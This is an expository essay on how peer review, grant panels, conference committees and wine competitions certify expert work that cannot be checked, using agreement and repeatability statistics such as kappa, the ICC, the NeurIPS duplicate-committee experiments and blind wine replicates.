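# How human institutions certify the quality of expert work that cannot be checked

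## Judging expert work that cannot be checked

Most societies rely on recognised bodies to decide which expert work deserves trust. Journals send manuscripts to reviewers, research funders convene panels, medical boards examine doctors, appeal courts review judgments and rating agencies grade bonds. Each of these bodies issues certifications, which are public verdicts that a piece of work, or the person who does it, meets a standard. Patients, investors and other scientists act on these verdicts because they lack the time or training to judge the work themselves. Much of this work cannot be compared with a known correct answer, so the verdict rests on other experts' opinions, and it is not obvious how anyone could find out whether those experts judged well. People who oversee AI systems face the same difficulty when a system produces work that they cannot check.

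A biologist asks a public funder for five years of salaries and laboratory time to find out whether a family of soil bacteria makes a new antibiotic. A panel of other biologists reads the proposal alongside sixty more and has to accept or refuse it that afternoon, before anyone has run the experiments. If the panel accepts, results arrive in five years. Even then, they don't clearly show whether the panel chose well, since a sound proposal can fail through bad luck and a careless one can lead to a discovery by chance. If the panel refuses, the experiments will probably never happen, and nobody will learn what they would have found.

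The panel lacks ground truth, meaning an answer fixed independently of the judges that someone can check a verdict against. Here, work is unverifiable if no ground truth is available when someone has to judge it, and it may never become available. The easiest work to judge is work that a person or a machine can check on the spot, such as a sum or a formal proof that software verifies line by line. Certifying such work does little more than save labour.

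Much expert work can be checked only late or in part. Traffic tests a bridge design over decades. A credit rating is tested when the bond falls due, but a single default does not show that a low estimate of the risk was wrong, and it takes many bonds to tell a good rater from a lucky one. Other work can never be checked, because no later event settles whether a prison sentence was fair or whether the right novel won the prize. The biologist's panel makes both kinds of judgment, since the proposals it funds will get a late and partial check and those it refuses will get none. A funder that studies its own record can therefore see the bad projects it paid for but hardly ever the good ones it turned away.

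### What the institutions certify

Peer reviewers, journal editors and grant panels certify different things when they approve a paper or proposal. A peer reviewer, a specialist whom a journal asks for an opinion, certifies that a manuscript's methods could support its claims and that the claims would matter to the field. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiment, so their approval doesn't guarantee that the result is true. The editor weighs the reviewers' advice and, by publishing, certifies that the paper deserves a place in that journal over other submissions. A grant panel certifies that the proposals it chooses are the most promising use of a fixed sum among those it considered.

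A licensing board certifies that a person, such as a doctor or an engineer, has reached a minimum of training and conduct, but not that any particular operation or bridge is good. An appeal court certifies that a lower court applied the law and followed proper procedure, and it mostly accepts the facts as the lower court found them. A credit rating agency certifies how likely a borrower is to repay, usually with a letter grade that ranks the borrower against others. Of the six, only the agency's grade gets something like a scheduled test, when the borrower's payments come due.

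### Credence goods

Economists have studied a version of this problem in repair shops. Phillip Nelson had distinguished a product's "search qualities", which a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from its "experience qualities", which the buyer cannot determine before the purchase. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the customer can typically tell afterwards whether a service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

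Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a car that needs only a motor adjustment. In what they call overtreatment, the mechanic replaces the whole engine, and the car runs, but the owner cannot tell the difference. In undertreatment, the mechanic does a cheap repair when the problem needed an expensive one. In overcharging, the mechanic correctly does the cheap repair but bills for the expensive one.

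Which of these frauds a customer should fear depends on what the customer can see. Suppose a car needs only a cheap repair, and the owner pays only if the car runs but never sees the work. A dishonest mechanic will do the cheap repair and bill for an expensive one, because doing the expensive one would only waste parts. Now suppose the owner asks to keep the replaced parts. The mechanic can no longer bill for work he hasn't done, so he carries out the unnecessary repair, provided that it earns him more than the cheap one. Many arrangements guard against one particular fraud. Warranties give sellers a reason not to undertreat, separating doctors from pharmacies removes the profit in prescribing too much, and published standard working times let customers check bills for padding.

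Researchers disagree about whether competition alone can keep experts honest. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, it can if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. It must be much cheaper for one seller to do both the diagnosis and the repair, so that the customer in effect stays with whoever made the diagnosis. And the customer must be able either to verify which treatment the seller provided or to hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in how burdensome they find a second opinion and let suppliers have longer or shorter queues, and in their model no equilibrium is free of fraud. The answer therefore depends heavily on how alike the customers are. Real patients are not alike, and a Swiss study that Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite found that the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven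 major operations.

The theory fits car repair better than it fits grant review. In every model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed, somebody can verify either what the expert did or whether it worked. A patient at least knows whether the pain stopped, but a funder that has refused a proposal has no comparable way to check its decision. The models also assume that the expert can find the right answer but may lie about it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside, in a footnote, the possibility that experts differ in diagnostic ability. With a grant panel, the main concern is how good the members' honest judgment is, since they usually have little to gain by misreporting what they think of a proposal, unless it comes from a rival or a friend.

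### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks how people without expertise can identify those who have it. In some fields they can do so directly, because an average adult can recognise whether the results are successful. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Aeronautical engineering is much harder to follow, but planes rarely crash, which gives outsiders a reason to trust the discipline as a whole, and therefore its licences and peer review.

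Nguyen calls such fields obvious, and calls a field subtle if outsiders have no test of this kind. Number theory is a fair example of a subtle field, because someone without training cannot tell a good proof from nonsense in the same notation. A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen takes the idea of judging one field through another from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who called it indirect calibration. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no link to an obvious one a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise an expert.

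Nguyen leaves open how many such islands exist. The paper's most likely candidates are morality and aesthetics, followed by philosophy, literary theory and perhaps macroeconomics. Elijah Millgram, whom Nguyen discusses, goes further, holding that every academic discipline is at least subtle. As evidence, Millgram points to university deans, who must approve appointments outside their own field but cannot judge the candidates without the department's recommendation. He adds that even the department often counts peer-reviewed publications instead of reading them, which leaves the judgement to a still narrower group of specialists. Isolation also comes in degrees. High-end finance before the mortgage crash had tests, but they were so obscure that for some years the field may have worked much like an island. Nguyen suggests calling such cases "cognitive swamps".

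Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even in fields without outside tests. He is replying to Michael Cholbi, who argued that advice from moral experts is useless because only people who do not need it can recognise a good adviser. Nguyen's answer is that expertise is not all or nothing. A generally competent person may be slow, have a blind spot or judge his own arguments poorly, and still recognise in someone else the ability he lacks. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that he finds, on reflection, better than his own, he has reason to rate the adviser more highly than himself. This is a decent defence of peer review in such fields, because authors are the people most likely to miss the flaws in their own work.

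The defence does not extend to the public, though. Sarah McGrath points out that morality has no equivalent of an eye examination, a test that everyone accepts whatever their opinions. Nguyen generalises the point: in any field without such a test, people with different sensibilities will pick different experts, or rank the same experts differently, so no certificate can settle a dispute between them. A like-minded group can license its own experts, but outsiders have no particular reason to accept the licence.

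Nguyen worries mainly about people who start out wrong. They use faulty judgement to choose advisers, hear their faults confirmed, and grow more confident, and on an island nothing from outside interrupts this. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without anyone being lazy or acting in bad faith. He writes about individuals and loose groups, but an institution can have the same structure. For example, editors choose reviewers whose judgement they respect, and some of those reviewers become editors.

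### What researchers can measure

Researchers cannot measure the quality of unverifiable work, so they study the verdicts on it. They look at several easily confused properties of these verdicts.

Agreement, which statisticians also call inter-rater reliability, is how consistently different judges give the same item the same verdict. Repeatability is how consistently one judge gives the same item the same verdict when judging it again blind, without knowing he has seen it before. Validity is how closely verdicts track the quality they are meant to measure. Bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something other than the quality of the work, as when reviewers rate a paper higher because its author is famous. Noise is unsystematic variation in verdicts on the same item.

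These properties require very different evidence. To measure agreement or repeatability, a researcher needs only the verdicts, either from two judges who read the same manuscript or from one judge who reads it twice. Measuring bias takes an experiment, or something close to one, in which the author's name changes and the manuscript stays the same. Measuring validity requires ground truth, which unverifiable work lacks, or a substitute for it. Researchers may therefore be tempted to measure agreement and treat it as evidence of validity.

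Agreement itself needs some care. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 papers and each accept 20. They both accept 8 and both reject 68, so they give the same verdict on 76 papers, which sounds respectable. But reviewers who accepted 20 papers each by rolling dice would match on about 68 of them, simply because both reject most of what they see. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed rate of matching verdicts and $p_e$ for the rate expected by chance,

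$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when judges agree less often than chance would predict. The low value describes these reviewers more fairly, because one rejected 12 of the 20 papers that the other accepted. But kappa depends on how selective the judges are. If both had accepted half the papers and still agreed on 76, chance would account for only 50 agreements and kappa would be 0.52.

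For scores on a scale, the usual measure of agreement between judges is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than between the judges. An ICC of 1 means that scores vary only because the items do. At 0, knowing which item a judge is scoring does not help predict the score.

### Splitting a score into its parts

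A small model makes it easier to see how these measures relate. Write the score that judge $j$ gives to item $i$ on occasion $t$ as

$$X_{ijt} = m + s_i + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}.$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is the part of the verdict on item $i$ that all judges share, $p_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s stable taste for or against that item, and $e_{ijt}$ is the noise of the occasion, such as tiredness or what the judge had just read. If the last three parts are independent and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.5, a single score has a variance of 2.5.

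Two judges' scores for the same manuscripts have only the shared part in common, so they correlate at 1/2.5 = 0.4, which is also the ICC. If one judge scores the same manuscripts twice, his two sets of scores share both that part and his own taste, so they correlate at 2/2.5 = 0.8. Such a judge is consistent and probably feels sure of his standards, yet his scores agree rather weakly with a colleague's. The difference between two judges' scores for the same manuscript has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, while the shared part varies across manuscripts with a standard deviation of only 1.

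Raters can agree with themselves more than they agree with each other. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant a face looks correlated at 0.37 between people and 0.62 within one person. Martinez, Funk and Todorov (2020), in *Quantifying idiosyncratic and shared contributions to judgment*, chose pictures of objects as a test case because raters are consistent with themselves about objects but disagree with each other. With only one score per judge, disagreement due to stable taste can't be distinguished from disagreement due to passing mood. Separating them takes a demanding design, since each judge has to score the items at least twice. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* tested its participants in two sessions for this purpose.

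A judge sees their own stable taste as a considered standard, but an applicant sees it as luck, because the journal could just as easily have sent the paper to somebody else. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Olivier Sibony, a co-author of the book *Noise*, counts each person's idiosyncratic responses as noise, along with the effects of the occasion and "level noise", the tendency of some raters to be more generous than others across the board. The model above leaves out differences in generosity. They do not affect a correlation, since subtracting a point from every score a judge gives does not alter the order, but they matter a great deal to an applicant who needs seven out of ten. Some versions of the ICC count these differences as disagreement and others do not, so two published ICCs are not always comparable.

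Agreement also depends on which items are judged. Suppose an editor rejects the weakest manuscripts before any reviewer sees them, and the variance of the shared part falls from 1 to 0.25. The reviewers' tastes and moods are the same, but their agreement drops from 0.4 to 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14. This is range restriction, the fall in a measured correlation when only items of similar quality are studied. It also affects attempts to measure validity. A funder can compare its panel's scores with later results only for the projects it funded, which all scored well.

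### Why neither number proves validity

The model requires only that judges have the shared part $s_i$ in common, although people usually read it as the quality of the work. If every reviewer in a field raises their scores for papers from famous universities by the same amount, that favour is also part of $s_i$. Suppose the shared variance of 1 is part true quality and part common prejudice, that these two are unrelated, and that individual tastes have nothing to do with quality. The table gives the result for different mixtures of quality and prejudice, for a single judge and for the average score of twenty judges.

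| Quality's share of the shared part | Correlation between two judges | One judge with himself | One judge's score with true quality | Twenty-judge average with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Half | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| One fifth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement and repeatability are identical in every row, so a researcher who knew both numbers exactly still could not tell which row described the field. Adding judges helps if the shared part of their judgments is mostly quality. If it is mostly prejudice, a larger panel gives more reproducible verdicts (two separate panels of twenty would correlate at 0.93), but the errors in them become reproducible too.

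Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose one judge's private taste is really insight, so that true quality is the part all judges see plus a part only he sees. His scores then correlate with quality at 0.89 and a colleague's at only 0.45. Their scores still correlate with each other at 0.4, and to an outsider he looks like any other reviewer with strong opinions.

An institution can also raise agreement among its reviewers without improving anyone's judgement. If an editor recruits only reviewers who share one judge's taste, agreement climbs from 0.4 to 0.8 because the panel now has that taste in common. But the panel is better at recognising good work only if that judge had real insight into quality.

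## Agreement: do reviewers of the same paper reach the same verdict?

When an editor sends a manuscript to two reviewers, researchers can measure how closely the two verdicts agree, and they have published such measurements since the 1960s. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17, which means that agreement was about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect.

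Even these figures may overstate agreement. Studies with more manuscripts reported lower agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the expected ICC falls from 0.40 with 100 manuscripts to 0.34 with 500. They attribute this to publication bias, in which journals publish small studies that find high agreement but publish disappointing results only if the sample is large. When they assumed that every study was estimating the same underlying figure, which gives large studies more weight, the average ICC fell to 0.23. They found no difference in agreement between disciplines, or between journals that hide authors' names from reviewers and journals that don't. But only seven of the 44 figures they analyzed came from the natural sciences and only three from journals known to hide names, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

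### What averaging buys

Editors rarely rely on one reviewer, and averaging several scores cancels some of the luck in each. Suppose that two single scores for the same paper correlate at $r$, and choose the scale so that a single score has a variance of 1. The part that all judges share then has variance $r$, and everything peculiar to one judge has variance $1-r$. Averaging $k$ independent judges leaves the shared part alone and divides the rest by $k$, so the averages of two separate panels correlate at

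$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of several reviewers' average score from the reliability of a single reviewer's score. At the meta-analysis's average of 0.34, three reviewers give 0.61, ten give 0.84, and it takes eighteen to reach 0.90. The first extra reviewers help most, since going from one to three adds 0.27 and going from ten to twelve adds about 0.02. If the true single-reviewer figure is 0.23, three reviewers give only 0.47.

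The formula assumes that judges score independently. Reviewers who talk before settling on their scores are influenced by the same discussion, and a second panel's discussion would have been different.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

Reviewers' scores are only one input to the decision on a paper. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at least three reviewers usually score each paper. The authors then reply, the reviewers discuss, and an area chair (a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers) recommends acceptance or rejection. The organisers have twice run this whole process in duplicate on a sample of papers.

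In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence describe the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to both. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%), and kappa was 0.33.

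That number should not have been shocking, since Lawrence had predicted 20%, Cortes had predicted 25%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was around 30%. The uproar came from another way of stating the same result, that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. This second figure is much less certain than the first, because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could be anywhere between 38% and 64%.

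By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). The organisers gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, whom they split at random into two committees. Neither committee knew that the other existed. The committees agreed on 561 papers, accepting 99 and rejecting 462, and disagreed on 203, or 23.0% of the 882. Authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing the first reviews.

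To see how good that is, suppose the committees had drawn lots. They accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees that accept at random with probability $a$ disagree if the first accepts and the second rejects, or the reverse, and each of these happens with probability $a(1-a)$. The expected disagreement is therefore

$$2a(1-a) = 2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 0.351.$$

Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, or $1 - 0.230/0.351 \approx 0.34$, which puts the committees about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Of their 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were of papers the other committee had rejected. If both committees had chosen at random, that share would have been 77.3%. So reviewing was about as inconsistent as in 2014, with no sign that growth had made it worse.

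The 2021 figures count withdrawn papers as agreements, although neither committee decided on them. Without these papers, disagreement rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31. Authors also knew that two committees were reviewing their paper, and for 50 papers they replied only to the committee that had given the higher score. This may have created some disagreement that did not come from the reviewers.

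### Why a stricter bar makes verdicts more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few as "spotlights" or oral presentations. The area chairs had also marked which of their decisions could move up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues could therefore work out how the two committees would have compared under a stricter or looser standard for acceptance.

| Papers that count as accepted | Share accepted | Rejected by the other committee | Expected by chance | Kappa |
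|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 0.08 |
| Accepted papers, minus the doubtful posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 0.25 |
| Papers as actually decided | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers, plus the near misses | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 0.35 |

The committees chose 29 and 25 papers as orals or spotlights and had three in common. Some of the decline is to be expected, because a paper's score from one committee is partly luck, and the higher the bar, the more luck a paper usually needs to clear it. In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If the scores follow a bell curve, a committee that accepts 22.7% of papers sets its bar 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, and its accepted papers average 1.33 above. The other committee would be expected to give those papers an average of 0.586 × 1.33, or 0.78, which is almost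 exactly at its own bar, so about half of them get in. If each committee accepts only 3.1%, the bar rises to 1.87 and the accepted papers average 2.26. The other committee would give those papers an average of about 1.32, well below its bar.

On these assumptions, the committees should have had about seven orals and spotlights in common. They had three, though with numbers this small the shortfall could be chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention another possible cause, that the chairs chose these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is more subjective than the score. Admitting the near misses left kappa almost unchanged, so a conference can't expect to become much more consistent by accepting more papers.

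### Estimates from public reviews

Duplicating reviews for the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the reviewers' workload. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, instead estimated disagreement from the public reviews of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The method divides the variation in scores into a part due to the papers and a part due to the reviewers, fits a rule that predicts decisions from scores, and then simulates two committees for every paper. For 2017 to 2025, by this estimate, two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of the papers that received a decision.

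Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021. With four reviewers per paper, probably the usual number that year, it predicted 21.9% disagreement among decided papers; the actual figure was 26.6%. With three reviewers it predicted 24.0%, which is within the margin of error. The test is not very demanding, however, because a simulation with reviewers about twice as noisy also passed. Disagreement seemed to rise over the nine years, but about two thirds of the rise came from authors increasingly withdrawing weak papers before a decision, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Huang is an independent researcher working alone who registered the analysis plan after starting to fit the model, and describes the main figures as exploratory. The figures offer rough support for the experiments.

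The simulated committees probably agree too much because the data contain only the final scores, which reviewers could revise after discussing the paper. The model therefore counts the effects of that discussion as part of the paper's quality. Something similar may have happened in the analysis of NeurIPS 2014. Cortes and Lawrence estimated from reviewers' scores that about half of the variation was shared between reviewers of the same paper, and they considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But 0.5 applies to single reviewers, and by the Spearman-Brown formula it implies a correlation of 0.75 between averages of three. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.55 between such averages implies about 0.29 for single reviewers. Huang's equivalent for 2021 is 0.26 or 0.32, depending on the number of reviewers. These figures are close to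 what the meta-analysis found for journals.

All of these figures compare reviewers of the same paper, but a conference also has to rank papers that have no reviewers in common. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers into 219 topics and found that papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers that scored about 5 in 2026, acceptance rates in two topics typically differed by six percentage points. They also report a gap from 6.6% to 52.6% between the five lowest and five highest topics among 55 fairly small groups, which they call a maximum, not a typical effect.

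The data do not show who is at fault, if anyone. Area chairs may be rightly allowing for harsh reviewers in one field, or they may be favouring fashionable topics. If a whole field marks harshly, that raises the measured agreement between reviewers in any calculation that covers several fields, just as a shared prejudice would.

### From low agreement to poor review

Bornmann and colleagues conclude that agreement between reviewers is quite limited and needs improvement. But low agreement does not necessarily mean that the reviewing is bad. Editors often choose reviewers because they know different things, so a difference between their verdicts need not be an error. Suppose a statistician and a clinician review the same 100 drug trials. Twenty have a fatal flaw in the analysis, which only the statistician can see, and twenty test something of no use to patients, which only the clinician can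 see. If the two problems are unrelated, four trials have both. The reviewers agree on those four and on the 64 sound trials, which is as often as chance predicts. Kappa is therefore 0, even though an editor who rejects every trial that either reviewer rejects would make no mistakes.

Several researchers have defended disagreement on such grounds. John Bailar, whom Bornmann and colleagues quote, regarded too much agreement as a sign that an editor had picked redundant reviewers. Liv Langfeldt argued that low agreement on a panel may mean that its members hold a wide range of views about what good research is. But the argument works better for individual reviewers than for committees. If each NeurIPS committee had successfully combined complementary experts, the two committees should have reached similar decisions, however much their members disagreed. They agreed only modestly, so differences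 in expertise can't fully explain the disagreement, unless three or four people are too few to cover the expertise a paper requires.

The inference also assumes that reviewers are answering the same question. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) collected ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines and assessed which have ground truth at the time of the decision. They found it relatively reliable only for completeness of reporting, limited for five criteria, including technical correctness, and unavailable for novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue. Reviewers must nevertheless combine such criteria into one number. Two reviewers might both give a paper 8 for rigour and 4 for originality. If one puts 80% of the weight on rigour and the other puts 80% on originality, their overall scores are 7.2 and 4.8. At NeurIPS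 the first would recommend acceptance and the second rejection, even though they gave the paper the same score on each criterion.

Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this happens, and propose that reviewers score each criterion separately and leave the weights to the programme committee. The idea is sensible, but their data give it only mixed support. Reviewers in 2014 also answered a separate question about a paper's likely impact. The two committees' average answers to this question correlated at 0.27, well below the 0.55 for overall quality. The impact question allowed only two answers, which tends to lower correlations, but the result still gives little reason to think that separate questions would remove most disagreement.

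Reviewers may agree more about bad papers than about good ones, in which case a single average understates their ability to screen. The 2014 results don't show this, even though a second committee upheld 82% of rejections and only half of acceptances. Both committees rejected about three quarters of the papers, so drawing lots at that rate would have upheld 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances. In both cases, the committees achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance. Cortes and Lawrence have a better reason to think that reviewers recognise weak papers more easily, because scores were weakly related to later citations among rejected papers and unrelated to them among accepted ones.

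Two committees can also reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers on which the two committees had split, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. If many papers of similar merit compete for the last places, an arbitrary choice among them does readers little harm, though a young author may lose a job because of it. Even co-authors, who know their papers better than any reviewer, disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked the papers they had written together.

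Borderline papers explain only part of the disagreement. When the organisers counted decisions that could easily have matched as consistent, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, which is still substantial. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. In other cases, one committee missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had found, which is evidence of poor review.

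A more direct approach is to grade the reviews themselves, but this requires another set of judges, and there is no accepted standard for a good review either. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, by Goldberg and colleagues, reports a randomised controlled trial and other experiments on such grading. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) cites it to warn that people who evaluate reviews are also prone to bias.

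### Disagreement as a signal

Disagreement can be useful to an editor who reads the reviews instead of just averaging their scores. If one reviewer gives a paper 3 because a proof fails and another gives it 8, the average of 5.5 describes neither opinion. The editor can ask a third person to check the proof, which may settle the matter. If the reviewers differ only over whether the subject is interesting, a third review just adds another preference, and the editor has to decide what the journal should publish. An editor can't tell these cases apart from a low kappa, but often can from the written reviews. Huang found that ICLR papers with a wide spread of scores were slightly less likely to be accepted than others with the same average, so area chairs may treat disagreement as a mild point against a paper.

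Disagreement between institutions also protects authors from errors that would otherwise be permanent. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no kind of paper is rejected every time. Suppose each of three journals has an even chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper. If their errors are independent, all three will reject it only one time in eight, but if they share a prejudice against it, it may never be published.

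## Repeatability: does one judge give the same verdict twice?

Two reviewers may disagree about a paper because they have different standards or because one of them was tired. A researcher can separate these explanations by giving one judge the same item twice without telling him, a method called a blind replicate. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct verdict, because identical items deserve the same verdict and any difference between the two scores is noise.

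Repeatability also sets a ceiling on validity. If a judge's two sets of scores correlate at $\rho$, the part that he can repeat makes up a share $\rho$ of their variance. The rest is noise and can't track anything. So even if the repeatable part is pure quality,

$$\text{correlation with true quality} \le \sqrt{\rho}.$$

If a judge's repeatability is 0.5, his verdicts can have a correlation of at most 0.71 with the work's actual quality. Low repeatability is therefore strong evidence against a judge, although high repeatability does not prove that his verdicts are valid.

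The judge must not recognise the item the second time, which makes repeatability hard to test for most expert work. Reviewers would recognise a manuscript they had already read, and most people remember a painting. Wine judges are much easier to test, because an organiser can pour several unmarked glasses from one bottle.

### Wine judges at the California State Fair

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a winery, wondered why wines like his could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's commercial wine competition to let him study how consistent its judges were.

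*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports results from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges tasted a series of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. About 10% of them kept their scores for the three samples within a single medal group, while another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, much as conference reviewers seem to recognise weak papers more easily than strong ones. Hodgson also analysed every panel's awards and found that only about half of the panels had based them solely on the quality of the wine.

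The 10% figure sounds worse than it is, because even a judge who gives a wine its usual medal 80% of the time will do so three times running only about half the time. If all the judges were equally consistent, a 10% success rate would mean that each gave a wine its usual medal a little less than half the time. Medal boundaries also exaggerate small differences. On the 100-point scale of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), gold starts at 90, so scores of 89, 90 and 91 span two medals. But boundaries can't explain a jump from bronze to gold, which on that scale means crossing the whole silver range.

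A producer can profit from this noise by entering many competitions. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) found that, of 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medallists won no award in at least one other competition. Winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning it at another. Luck alone could produce numbers like these. If a wine has a 15% chance of gold at each of four competitions, regardless of its quality, it has a 48% chance of winning at least one.

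### Later tests of wine judges

Australian experts did better. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawell and Godden, 2008) analysed 15 years of scores from 571 people, mostly winemakers, who had taken an advanced tasting course. The organisers hid duplicates in large flights, and the tasters scored each wine out of 20. The study distinguishes three kinds of consistency: whether a taster's two sets of scores correlate, whether the scores match, and whether each wine stays in the same quality category. If a taster gives every wine two more points the second time, the two sets correlate perfectly, but the scores don't match and some wines may change category.

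Most tasters gave the duplicates similar scores, and the scores fell in the same category moderately to very often. But the correlation between duplicate scores was statistically significant for only two thirds of the tasters with red wines and half with whites. Significance is a low bar, since it means only that chance alone would rarely produce such a match, though a taster who scored few duplicates could miss it through bad luck. Combining three tasters' scores made the results for reds more consistent.

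*The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), by Jeffrey Bodington, reaches a conclusion between these two. In four tastings with hidden replicates, judges rarely repeated themselves exactly but came closer than chance would predict. About a third were within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds were within two ranks. Bodington therefore treats a rating as a random draw from a distribution rather than as the judge's fixed opinion of the wine. A critic who gave a wine 91 might have given it 88 or 93 on another day.

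Wine judges also seem to be less consistent than most other professionals. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared them with experts in six other fields, including medicine, auditing and clinical psychology. The Wine Gourd's *Are the quality scores from repeat tastings correlated?* (2018) gives the average reproducibility in those fields as 49–83%, based on 41 studies, and puts wine at 8–55%. The comparison is a little unfair to wine judges because wine changes as it stands in the glass and tastes different after a sweet wine than after a dry one. A written medical case stays the same, and the doctor may remember it on a second reading.

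A judge can also be consistent for a bad reason. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey. Judges who could see the labels in a replicate test would probably score more consistently, because the label would bias them the same way each time. Similarly, Gawel and Godden suspect that tasters in Australia repeated their scores for reds more reliably because they could see how deep the colour was. Colour tends to go with flavour in red wine, so this cue is at least useful.

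### Order and appearance in music competitions

Musicians can't give exactly the same performance twice, but researchers can test whether something irrelevant to the performance affects the verdict. In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (1996), Flores and Ginsburgh examined whether playing order affected the final rank of violinists and pianists at this Brussels competition. According to the musicians' website Kimball Trombone, their data from 1951 to 1993 showed a statistically significant bias against those who played early.

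Discussion among the jurors is an unlikely cause if the jury has always voted as it does now. In *Jury Talk*, its chair, Gilles Ledure, describes individual, anonymous votes with no deliberation. More probably, many jurors independently became more generous as the competition went on. An agreement study would not detect this error, because the jurors share it. A blind replicate would reveal it if the two copies came at different points in the programme.

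A better-known finding about music juries is much less secure. The psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay took six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten piano competitions and asked people to guess the winner. Live Science reports that 103 professional musicians and 106 novices did no better than chance (one in three) when they heard only the sound. Both groups picked the winner more than half the time when they watched silent video.

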